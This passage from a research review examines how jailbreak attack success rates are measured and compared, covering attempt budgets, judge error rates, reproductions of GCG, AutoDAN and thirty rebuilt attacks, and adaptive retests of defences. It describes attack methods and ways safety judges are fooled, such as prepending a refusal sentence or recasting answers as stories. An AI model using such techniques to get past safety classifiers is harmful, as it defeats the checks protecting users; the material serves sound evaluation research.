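In the same rerun on Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five responses, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. With 200 requests, TAP's early lead of 17 points is well outside the sampling error, while Best-of-N's later lead of 4.5 points is about as large as the error. It is therefore safe to conclude only that TAP's advantage disappears with a large budget.

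He and colleagues equalise only the number of responses from the target model, the one resource that every attack uses. ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate, 98.7%, with about four target responses per request. But it often called its own language model many times before sending anything to the target, so an attacker who pays for both models might prefer another attack.

Nguyen and colleagues report a larger change in results between two comparisons of the same attacks on Vicuna, an open chat model. DeepInception places the request inside a layered fictional story, and the rewriting attack has a model rephrase the request repeatedly. In the main benchmark, DeepInception got one response per request, while rewriting got up to 25, from five separate searches of up to five rounds each. The follow-up gave DeepInception five responses and limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds.

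| Attack | Original budget | ASR | Revised budget | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses | 66% |
| Rewriting | 5 searches, up to 25 responses | 64% | 1 search, up to 5 responses | 16% |

Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind once both attacks had the same limit on responses. But rewriting also lost four of its five starting points, and each search explores different prompts because every revision builds on the last. Nguyen and colleagues therefore don't attribute the whole swing to the number of responses.

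The formula from earlier gives a rough check on these scores. If a single search succeeds on 16% of requests, five independent searches would succeed on about 58% if all requests were equally hard. Rewriting scored 64% with five searches, so losing the other four could explain most of its drop. For DeepInception, the same calculation gives 85% after five attempts, based on a single-attempt rate of 32%, but the measured figure was 66%. One would expect a shortfall like this if the story works easily on some requests and hardly ever on others. Each ASR comes from a single run on 50 requests, so these calculations can only suggest explanations.

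A single attack's score can also change if a request counts as a success when any of several settings works. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR on Mistral 7B with each of PAIR's three standard instruction templates. The best template succeeded on 69% of 100 requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. They also tried 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model a cipher. The average setting succeeded on 16% of requests and the best on 81%, but at least one setting succeeded on every request. A paper could correctly report 16%, 81% or 100% for the same attack on the same model, depending on how it defined success.

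Maple and colleagues take the gap between the best setting and all settings combined as evidence that different settings break different requests. They may be right, but combining 36 settings also means making 36 attempts instead of one. They didn't sample the best setting 36 times, so their experiment can't separate the effect of varying the settings from the effect of making more attempts. The rerun of GE could separate the two effects because it took 49 responses from every setting.

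### Successes that do not repeat

A best-of-392 success can be hard to reproduce. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, the attacker will probably find a harmful answer among 392 responses, but another response to the same request has a 99% chance of failing. Scores from one response per request are also unstable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying when the sampling conditions changed. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, and judging each prompt by a single response misclassified 7.6% of them.

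Instead of using best-of-$K$, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if all $k$ evaluations found a harmful response. If the evaluations are independent and each has probability $p$ of finding one, the chance that all of them do is $p^k$. A jailbreak that succeeds in 90% of evaluations therefore has a 35% chance of succeeding in ten out of ten, but is practically certain to succeed in at least one.

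Across 11 combinations of attack, target model and judge, requiring ten passes instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, with PAIR ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N.

The size of these drops is uncertain. Monteuuis and colleagues say they used ten evaluation prompts, so each prompt accounts for ten percentage points of ASR in a single run. In their appendix, however, they compute confidence intervals as if there were 1,000 prompts, although the prompts come from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests. It is clearer that the drops came from the judges, which were language models with some randomness in their verdicts. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judges' temperature to zero, requiring ten passes gave the same ASR as requiring one.

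## The same responses under different judges

Nguyen and colleagues compared eight jailbreaks. One of them translates the harmful request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, which are rare in models' training text, and then translates the replies back into English. A keyword rule scored this attack as successful 96.0% of the time, the highest rate of the eight. A language model following the StrongREJECT scoring instructions gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The fine-tuned classifier from the Generation Exploitation paper gave it 62.7%, again the highest. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over three models, with 50 AdvBench requests on each.

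| Attack | Keyword rule | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search over prompts) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
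| In-context examples | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The table shows how much the scores depend on the judge. Apart from the in-context attack, which scores low in every column, the Qwen3 ranking is almost exactly the reverse of the keyword ranking. The table is a poor guide to which attack is best, because the attacks had different attempt budgets.

The keyword rule counts a request as a success if any of the translation attack's four replies contains no refusal phrase. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. One request asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, and the model returned a clumsy sentence about such a letter. The keyword rule counts this as a success because the sentence doesn't contain "I'm sorry". The StrongREJECT instructions treat a response with no relevant content as a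 refusal, which sets its score to zero.

That makes 2.7% more believable than 96.0%, but it doesn't validate the Qwen3 judge. Two judges can disagree because they define success differently or because one of them makes mistakes. Only independent labels on individual responses can show which, and nobody has collected them for this experiment. In the reading of Vicuna's responses, 19 did something other than translate, but the Qwen3 judge passed only three requests on that model. Neither judge is always stricter, since the classifier gave DeepInception no successes in 150 cases and Qwen3 gave it 56.

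The Qwen3 column may also be biased, because Qwen3 helped produce some of the attacks it judged. It wrote the persuasive prompts, which ranked first in that column. But it also guided the search in PAIR, which ranked only sixth, so sharing a model with the judge isn't always an advantage.

### What StrongREJECT added

The weakness of keyword rules was well known by 2026. StrongREJECT came out in 2024, and as Gao (2026) recalls in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, it showed that many jailbreaks with high ASRs were "empty": the model didn't refuse, but it said little of any use. The StrongREJECT instructions ask the judge whether the model refused, how convincing the answer is and how specific it is, the last two on a scale from 1 to 5. With $r=1$ for a refusal, $c$ for convincingness and $s$ for specificity, the score is

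$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

which runs from 0 to 1. Nguyen and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a success, so two ratings of 3 fail, while a 3 and a 4 pass. (They still have to verify that their code rescaled the ratings in this way.) The instructions tell the judge to pick the higher rating when in doubt, so harsh marking is an unlikely explanation for the 2.7%.

Papers have since moved away from keyword matching, but not towards a single standard. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only 14 used keyword matching, while 39 used specialised classifiers and 35 used language-model judges, often in combination. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took their definition from someone else's dataset, classifier or judge prompt.

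### How judge errors turn into ASR errors

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, the share of responses that really are harmful. The judge flags a fraction TPR of these (its true-positive rate) and a fraction FPR of the harmless remainder (its false-positive rate). The ASR that a paper should expect to report is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

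Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear to differ. Suppose attacks truly succeed on half of the requests for both systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On system A, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16. Out of 100 responses, it flags 38 of the 50 harmful ones and 8 of the 50 harmless ones, for an ASR of 46%. On system B, the rates are 0.90 and 0.30, so it flags 45 and 15, for an ASR of 60%. The 14-point difference in ASR comes entirely from the judge, and reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal it.

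If the error rates are the same for both systems, the formula gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}_A]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}_B]=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)$$

A judge that flags 90% of harmful responses and 30% of harmless ones on both systems would shrink a true gap of ten points to six but would not reverse the order. An inaccurate judge can therefore still rank methods correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them and it flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones.

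In practice, judges don't seem to be equally strict across attacks and models. Beyer and colleagues scored 5,269,564 responses with two widely used judges, the HarmBench classifier and a small model fine-tuned for StrongREJECT. The two judges' ASRs differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and by up to 24% across target models, even though the four models in that comparison all derive from Mistral 7B. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge was wrong, but the size of the disagreement clearly depends on the attack and the target model.

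Chouldechova and colleagues report that two judges often took Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for harm, a mistake they rarely made with other models. The paper also reports that the classifier in the Generation Exploitation study flagged responses that consisted only of end-of-text or unknown-word markers, until the researchers filtered them out. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a request may produce more such output, and therefore more false positives, than attacks in ordinary English.

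False positives also accumulate with attempts. The judge in the earlier example wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success reaches 63% after 100 responses, so an attack that never works could have a measured ASR of 63%. Real errors are probably correlated, because a judge that misreads one refusal is likely to misread similar ones. That would lower the figure, but an attack with a large attempt budget still gets more chances to benefit from the judge's mistakes.

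### Judges against human labels

Wan and colleagues ran GCG on all 520 AdvBench requests against Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B. The first author then labelled all 1,040 responses, including the obvious refusals, and found 48 successes, an ASR of 4.6%. The table shows the accuracy and ASR of four of the eight judges on the same responses, calculated from their error counts.

| Judge | Successes missed | False alarms | Accuracy | ASR |
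|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 7 | 27 | 96.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 97.8% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 97.4% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 92.3% | 5.6% |

All four judges look accurate because most responses are refusals that are easy to recognise, but the keyword rule overstates the ASR by about 40% and the HarmBench classifier understates it by about 30%. OpenAI Moderation comes closest to the human ASR because its misses and false alarms happened to nearly cancel out. It performs by far the worst on individual responses. Of the 58 responses it flagged, only 13 were labelled successes by humans.

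The judges' errors did not cancel out within each model. The human labels gave almost the same ASR for Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look safer, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes it look less safe. The classifier missed many Llama 3 answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. The moderation tool flagged 34 harmless Llama 3 responses, of which 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The tool receives only the response, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

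Larger differences persisted when the judge changed. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that removes the model's internal signal associated with refusal. It scored 58 to 91 points higher than GCG under all eight judges.

Gao's test used 596 responses from the validation set of the HarmBench classifier, each with three human labels. Because a much larger share of the responses is harmful here, a judge that misses harmful responses has a greater effect. Gao reports precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful, and recall (the TPR). These figures imply the following ASRs.

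| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% | |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 3% |

The same responses could therefore support a report of a serious vulnerability or of a nearly safe model. Gao recommends multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision, as in the last column. This works well for the HarmBench classifier, which misses little. It does nothing useful for the two Qwen models, because the product equals $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha$ and still leaves out every success that the judge missed. Recovering $\alpha$ requires both error rates:

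$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

and these have to come from labelled responses like the ones in the comparison.

Gao's results don't justify rejecting language-model judges in general. The three models were small, and Gao didn't tune the prompt, so its wording may account for some of the missed harm. The classifier also had an advantage because it was tested on its own validation set. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, GPT-4o with a prompt that stated criteria for harm agreed best with the human labels, but those labels reflected one person's reading of one written guideline.

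### Style and length

A judge's error rates can change even when the harmful content stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news item and a story. A human annotator who saw only the rewritten versions agreed with the original labels on at least 99% of them.

The story versions changed the judges' verdicts much more. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful responses, but its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. With these rates in the ASR formula, the ASR a paper would report falls from 55% to 39% under the HarmBench classifier when the responses become stories, and rises from 54% to 58% under Llama Guard 3. The true rate is 50%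 throughout. Each class has only 50 responses, so one changed verdict moves a rate by two points, but the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more harmful responses when they were stories. An attack such as DeepInception, which asks for fiction, could look weak under that classifier just because its responses are stories.

Deliberate changes to the responses cause judges to make more errors. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on the original responses, but it missed every harmful response when Eiras and colleagues added harmless text before and after it. In Gao's test, adding one refusal sentence before a harmful answer reversed between 39% and 88% of the language-model judges' correct detections, though the highest figure comes from only 16 responses. The added refusal almost never changed the HarmBench classifier's verdict. However, the classifier changed its verdict on 21 of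 30 harmful responses when Gao used GCG to search for a string of tokens that would mislead it.

Response length is an older problem. HarmBench reported in 2024 that measured ASRs fell as the target model generated more tokens, and Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judges make different errors on long responses than on short ones. A longer answer is more likely to contain one of the phrases on a keyword rule's list. Eiras and colleagues also found that the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 94% as they appended more harmless text.

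Many later studies, including Gao's, grade only the first 512 tokens, which removes one source of variation. Beyer and colleagues prefer to grade the complete response because that is what a user reads. They also note that the field still has no agreed standard, so two papers can use the same judge but grade different parts of the same response.

### The "coin flip" audit

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) give the harshest assessment of automated judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. On a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, four judges did little better than guessing, with an average accuracy of 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption.

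Correcting for judge errors also changed the ranking of the attacks. In the case that Schwinn and colleagues highlight, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before they multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, and the lowest afterwards. This gives reason to doubt comparisons with large attempt budgets, including the rerun in which Best-of-N averaged 81%.

To save labelling effort, Schwinn and colleagues first ran the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge and sent only the responses it flagged to human annotators. This removed nearly all of the plain refusals, which any judge would have recognised. StrongREJECT had misclassified all the harmless responses that remained, so other judges were likely to misclassify them too. An accuracy of 57% on this set therefore measures how well judges classify responses that another judge has already flagged. On the unfiltered GCG responses that Wan and colleagues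 labelled, even a keyword rule was right 97% of the time.

Other checks on less selective samples also found false positives. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3, one of the four judges in the audit, matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes a check on AI agents with equal numbers of judged successes and failures, where two judges agreed with the human reading in 94% and 98% of cases. All the errors of these three judges were false positives, although another judge in the first paper, ShieldGemma, missed ten responses that the human raters had counted as compliant. In the agent study, about 12% of one judge's reported successes and about 4% of the other's were wrong. Those error rates are much lower than the audit suggests.

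The filter also means that the audit can lower an attack's ASR but never raise it, because annotators never saw the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed. If StrongREJECT misses more successes from one attack than from another, the corrected ranking can still be wrong.

The printed class sizes are also inconsistent. The paper gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. StrongREJECT was a decent judge in this setting if 78% of the flagged responses were harmful, but if only 22% were, nearly four in five of its reported successes were false. The paper also reports that responses became rarer as the harm rating rose from 1 to 5, which fits the counts and suggests that the percentages are swapped.

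Even with the lower figure, Best-of-N falls to last place only if its ASR is multiplied by precision. That is the right calculation if the attacker stops at the first flagged response, but Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts per request and can continue past that point. At a precision of 22%, one flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success, while ten have a 92% chance of including at least one, if the errors are independent. Schwinn and colleagues make a similar calculation themselves and recommend collecting several flagged responses per request. The audit therefore gives good reason to distrust Best-of-N's reported ASRs, but not to conclude that it is the weakest attack.

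### GuidedBench and the fall from 90% to 30%

Huang and colleagues built GuidedBench to replace general impressions of harm with a guideline for each question. The guideline lists the items and steps an attacker would need, 4.3 on average, and a language model checks which ones the response contains. Reported ASRs for some jailbreaks exceeded 90% on earlier benchmarks, but the highest on GuidedBench was 30.2%, for AutoDAN.

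The two numbers measure different things. The 30.2% is an average of AutoDAN's scores on two Llama models, 16.8% and 43.6%, and each score is the average share of checklist points that the responses met. If every response met half of its points, GuidedBench would report 50%, while a yes-or-no judge might report anything from 0% to 100%. Huang and colleagues also removed questions that models answer without a jailbreak and rewrote many others. The 60-point drop combines the effects of new questions, different models and a new definition of ASR, so it is weak evidence of how much the old judges inflated ASR.

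A smaller experiment in an early version of the paper is more informative because it holds the responses fixed. Huang and colleagues used a language model to find responses that existing judges had misjudged, then scored them with six systems. In 289 cases the response merely rephrased the request, and 195 of these came from MultiJail, an attack that works through other languages. The keyword rule, which looks for refusal phrases, gave these responses an average score of 87.5%, the HarmBench classifier 64.0%, StrongREJECT 16.6% and GuidedBench 5.1%. Counting such responses as successes also put the low-resource-language attack first under the keyword rule, and the HarmBench score shows that a trained classifier can make the same mistake. The sample contains only misjudged cases, so it doesn't show how common they are.

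Changing the language model that does the checking also causes at least 76% less variance in GuidedBench's scores than in the other systems' scores. That makes the results easier to reproduce, though several models can agree on a wrong answer. Using a checklist still leaves open what should count as harm. In one example, a model plays a sarcastic character who explains how to clone a debit card and mentions a card skimmer with malware on it. The response gets two of five points on GuidedBench and zero on StrongREJECT.

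Wan and colleagues had the same difficulty with a fake-news request. Llama 3 answered it with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, which Llama Guard 3 flagged for violence and the HarmBench classifier treated as parody. For their own labels, Wan and colleagues decided that instructions for weapons or hacking count as harmful even if they wouldn't work, but that fake news has to be plausible enough to do damage. Another team could reasonably decide otherwise, and would then get different ASRs even if both teams' judges made no mistakes.

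## Rerunning published attacks: GCG and thirty reproductions

The paper that introduced GCG reports an ASR of 57.0% on Llama 2 7B Chat with AdvBench. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, reran GCG as a baseline for their own attack and got 45.4%. The two tests had little more than the model in common, although Huang and colleagues describe the dataset, model and evaluation system as the same and cite the scores as an example of conflicting results.

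The 57.0% comes from AdvBench's exact-string task, but Liu and colleagues tested harmful instructions. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* reports 56.0% for harmful instructions, so that is the number to compare with 45.4%, though the remaining conditions differ too.

| | GCG's own paper | AutoDAN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | First 100 | All 520 |
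| Optimisation steps | 500 | Up to 1,000, with early stopping |
| Chat set-up | Default conversation template | No system prompt |
| Counts as a success | A reasonable attempt to comply, with human judgement where needed | No phrase from an extended list of refusals |
| ASR | 56.0% | 45.4% |

The extra steps should have helped GCG in the rerun. The longer refusal list can only have hurt it, since any response containing "illegal" now counts as a failed attack, even a harmful answer that ends with a warning. Chance could also explain much of the 10.6-point gap, which is about as large as the 95% margin for comparing 100 requests with 520.

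The choice of requests may matter even more. To check their judges, Liu and colleagues also had five people label GCG's responses to the first 50 requests. The ASR on those 50 was 14% by both the keyword rule and the human majority. If the responses come from the main run, GCG succeeded on about 49% of the other 470 requests, and a paper that tested only the first 50 would have reported less than a third of the full score. The two 14% figures match by coincidence. The two sets of verdicts agree on 76% of the responses, so only one of the seven successes under the keyword rule was also a success for the human majority.

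GCG can also search for a single string that works on many requests, and the published scores for this, again on Llama 2 7B Chat and AdvBench, are further apart. GCG's own paper optimised one string on 25 instructions and reports 84% on 100 others. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) optimised on 10 instructions and reports an average of 26.7% on the remaining 510.

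### Does AutoDAN beat GCG?

AutoDAN starts from jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the most promising prompts. In the AutoDAN paper, its better version leads GCG by 15 points on Llama 2 7B Chat. Three later papers use both attacks as baselines for a third method: *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024), *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* (2024) and *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). None of the three has an obvious stake in whether AutoDAN or GCG scores higher.

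| Source | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 45.4% | 60.8% |
| *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* | 41.0% | 13.1% |
| *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* | 39% to 45%, depending on the metric | 0% |
| *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* | 42.0% | 10.0% |

GCG's score hardly changes in the rerun, but AutoDAN's falls sharply. *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* attributes the difference to the missing system prompt in the original AutoDAN experiments, and restores the default one for every model. Liu and colleagues, who developed AutoDAN, acknowledge that it does poorly on Llama 2 with a robust system prompt. The rerun therefore reverses the ranking of the two attacks, at least for Llama 2 with its default system prompt. On Mistral 7B, though, AutoDAN beats GCG on two of three metrics.

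Two different attacks named AutoDAN appeared in the same month, so anyone who copies these numbers also has to check which one they belong to. The paper that introduced the other attack, also titled *AutoDAN* (2023), reports yet another GCG score for Llama 2 7B Chat, 33.3% on the requests used for optimisation and 11.7% on others.

### Small differences in the code

Papers that use the same dataset, model and judge can still differ in many details of their code. Beyer and colleagues varied details that a careful researcher could set either way, running GCG on Llama 3.1 8B for 250 steps with the first 100 HarmBench requests. They tested the attack string at every step and counted a request as a success if any of its strings worked, so their scores aren't comparable with those above.

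| Version of GCG | ASR |
|---|---|
| Reference version: Meta's chat template, strict token filter, 16-bit numbers | 77% |
| Chat template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Token filter from nanoGCG, a widely used implementation | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Meta recommends one chat template for its Llama models, but Hugging Face's library supplies a slightly different one by default. A researcher who loads the model in the usual way gets the Hugging Face version without choosing it.

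GCG searches over tokens, but a real attacker types text, which software then splits into tokens. Some token sequences can never result from typed text, so GCG needs a filter to exclude them. For example, GCG may find a string whose first token the software would merge with the end of the request. The attack then works in the experiment, but nobody could type it into a chat window. nanoGCG checks its strings by converting them to text and back, but misses merges between the request and the string. It also lets through some control tokens, which users shouldn't be able to enter. Fixing the filter changed the ASR by only one point here. Allowing non-ASCII characters, which include accented letters and other scripts, gives GCG more tokens to choose from, yet the ASR fell by four points.

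Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each of a model's weights. Researchers often use 8-bit weights to fit a model onto a smaller graphics card. This changes the model slightly, and GCG's attack success rate was six points lower with 8-bit weights.

The range from 71% to 85% combines two of these changes, the template and the precision. With 100 requests, the smaller differences could be chance, particularly since GCG picks its candidate replacements at random. The 30-point drop in ASR from omitting the system message is less likely to be chance. AutoDAN, however, seems to have benefited on Llama 2 from having no system prompt, so a reader who learns that a paper omitted the system prompt can't tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

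The most troubling error in these experiments is omitting a whitespace token. Llama 2 starts every response with this token. GCG searches for a string that makes a chosen opening phrase likely, and if the programmer leaves the whitespace out of that phrase, the search has to work against the model's tendency to produce it first. After 250 steps on Llama 2 7B Chat, GCG reached 91% with the whitespace and 63% without it. The program runs normally either way, and the whitespace disappears when tokens are turned back into text, so reading the responses won't reveal the mistake. A team with this bug in its GCG baseline would overstate its own attack's advantage by 28 points.

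The choice of opening phrase also affects GCG's results. In *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking*, replacing the standard phrase with a shorter, more general one cut GCG's ASR from 42% to 20%. Beyer and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how readily they produce the standard phrase, even in answer to a harmless request, so a model that would agree in different words can look safer than it is.

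### Rebuilding thirty attacks

After all this, one might expect few published jailbreak scores to survive a rerun. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, rebuilt 30 attacks with AI agents and mostly got close to the original numbers. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. A planning model (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the paper with its appendices and writes a specification of the attack, including prompts, default settings and retry rules.
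2. A coding model (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) turns the specification into a program within a shared framework and fixes it until it runs.
3. An auditing model (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it. If anything is missing or different, the coding model has to revise it, up to a fixed number of rounds.
4. The finished program attacks the model used in the paper, with the paper's dataset and settings and, where feasible, its judge.
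5. If the ASR is more than 10 points below the published one, another coding agent gets one chance to find the cause and repair it.

Usable official code was available for 22 of the attacks, and the agents consulted it wherever the paper was unclear. Building an attack took 28 minutes on average. For each paper, Fang and colleagues tried to match one result, usually the one for the most recent GPT model in the main results table.

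The rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 points higher than the published ones on average. This average is a poor measure of accuracy because positive and negative differences cancel out, and they ranged from −16 to +20 points. The mean absolute difference was 5.7 points. Based on the two ASRs listed for each attack, 18 of the 30 reproductions came within five points of the published result, and six differed by more than ten. An ASR near 85% on 100 requests has a margin of error of about ±7 points, so chance could explain many of these differences.

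High scores are also easier to match. Half of the 30 published ASRs were above 90%, where almost any working version of the attack would score close to the published figure. The reproductions of these 15 attacks scored 3.2 points lower than published on average, and the other 15 scored 3.7 points higher. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a reproduction cannot exceed a published ASR of 100%. Fang and colleagues recognise the problem and also compared four reproductions with the original code by hand. They found changed defaults and some unused fallback code, but the attacks worked in essentially the same way.

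### What the authors' code adds

Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of the attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as well. The mean attack success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The papers had reported 77.0%, about midway between the two.

The benefit varied widely. It was about five points for EquaCode, which mostly fills in a template, but 49 points for GTA, a multi-turn attack built around game-theory scenarios. GTA's published ASR is 100%, but a rival team that reimplemented it from the paper in good faith might have got 51% and reported that its own method easily beat GTA. The code mostly supplied defaults and formatting that the papers left out, such as longer role descriptions and strict rules for the output.

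These five attacks included those with the largest gains over their published scores, so 20 points is probably too high as a general estimate. In the full set, the eight attacks without usable code averaged 4.5 points below their published scores, and the 22 with code averaged 2.0 points above.

### How far to trust the match

The repair step was applied only to attacks that scored below their published results. It reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 to 7.6 points, which raised the mean difference across all 30 by about 1.7 points. Without the repairs, the mean would have been around −1.5 instead of +0.26. Four attacks ended up more than 10 points above their published scores, and none of them got a similar second look. One of these, SATA-MLM, beat its published ASR by 20 points partly because the rebuilt version retries more effectively, so it is a more effective attack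 than the published one but not a faithful reproduction. Checking low scores more closely is a sensible way to find bugs, since most bugs weaken an attack, but it means that the near-zero average can't show whether papers tend to exaggerate.

Fang and colleagues also changed some of the judges, using GPT-4o where three of the original papers had relied on people. A similar ASR could then mean that the reproduced attack matches the original, or that it is weaker and GPT-4o is more lenient than the human judges were.

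The agents also affected the outcome. When Fang and colleagues replaced the planning model with Kimi K2.5, GTA's ASR fell from 100% to 46%. Without a planning model it was 94%, so a bad plan did much more damage than no plan. The same replacement lowered ReNeLLM's ASR by 18 points and raised that of PUZZLED, a simpler attack, by three.

The most important limit is the selection of attacks. Fang and colleagues considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and they excluded attacks that need access to a model's internals, including GCG. All 30 matched results are for commercial models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The provider of such a model handles the chat template, numerical precision and whitespace, so an outside team has fewer chances to get them wrong. This probably explains much of the contrast with the GCG experiments. It also makes the good match weak evidence about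 attacks on open models. The benchmark consortium MLCommons has failed to reproduce some published scores.

### Reproducible but not comparable

Most of the 30 published ASRs are reproducible, meaning that another team that follows the same procedure gets about the same result. As a group, however, they are not comparable, because they were measured under different conditions. They come from 14 combinations of dataset, target model and judge, and no combination covers more than seven attacks. Even within a single combination, the attempt budgets differ.

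TAP has a published attack success rate of 94% on GPT-4o. One version of JAIL-CON, which makes a model work on two tasks at once, has a published rate of 92% on the same model, though with a different dataset and judge. The rebuilt attacks scored 86% and 91% respectively, reasonably close to the published figures. A reader might conclude that the two attacks are about equally strong.

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, from Llama 2 7B Chat to GPT-5.1, using AdvBench and a single GPT-4o judge. On GPT-5.1, JAIL-CON succeeded on 94% of requests and TAP on none. The published scores were reproducible, but they did not predict how the two attacks would compare on a newer model.

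Whole families of attacks also switched rank between models. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts in response to the target's answers had an average attack success rate of 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that simply sample many variants. On GPT-5.1, the averages were 26.8% and 50.9%. Rankings of models are more reliable if many attacks agree, but an average can hide a serious weakness. The open model GPT-OSS-120B had a mean success rate of only 9%, and 15 of the 30 attacks never succeeded, yet one attack, Mousetrap, worked on 82% of the requests.

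The common test still does not control for budget or tuning. Fang and colleagues kept each attack's budget and settings from its own paper because they wanted to preserve the attacks as published. PAIR and GTA used far more tokens per request than ReNeLLM or EquaCode, so a higher ASR may partly reflect a larger budget. Fang and colleagues also did not retune the attacks for each target. TAP scored 0% on GPT-5.1 with settings chosen for much older models, and it might do better if tuned for GPT-5.1.

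## Jailbreak defences retested against stronger attacks

Like TAP's 0% on GPT-5.1, the low ASRs reported for most defences may only show that nobody tuned the attack. Researchers usually test a defence on a fixed list of attack prompts, or with a standard attack at its default settings. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) retested 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported ASRs near zero, but most of the retested ASRs were above 90%.

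### Twelve defences, one at a time

Nasr and colleagues chose defences that cover a wide range of techniques. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen the model's inputs or outputs. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

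The retest used jailbreaks against only RPO and Circuit Breakers. It tested the other ten defences with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document or other data that the model processes for a user.

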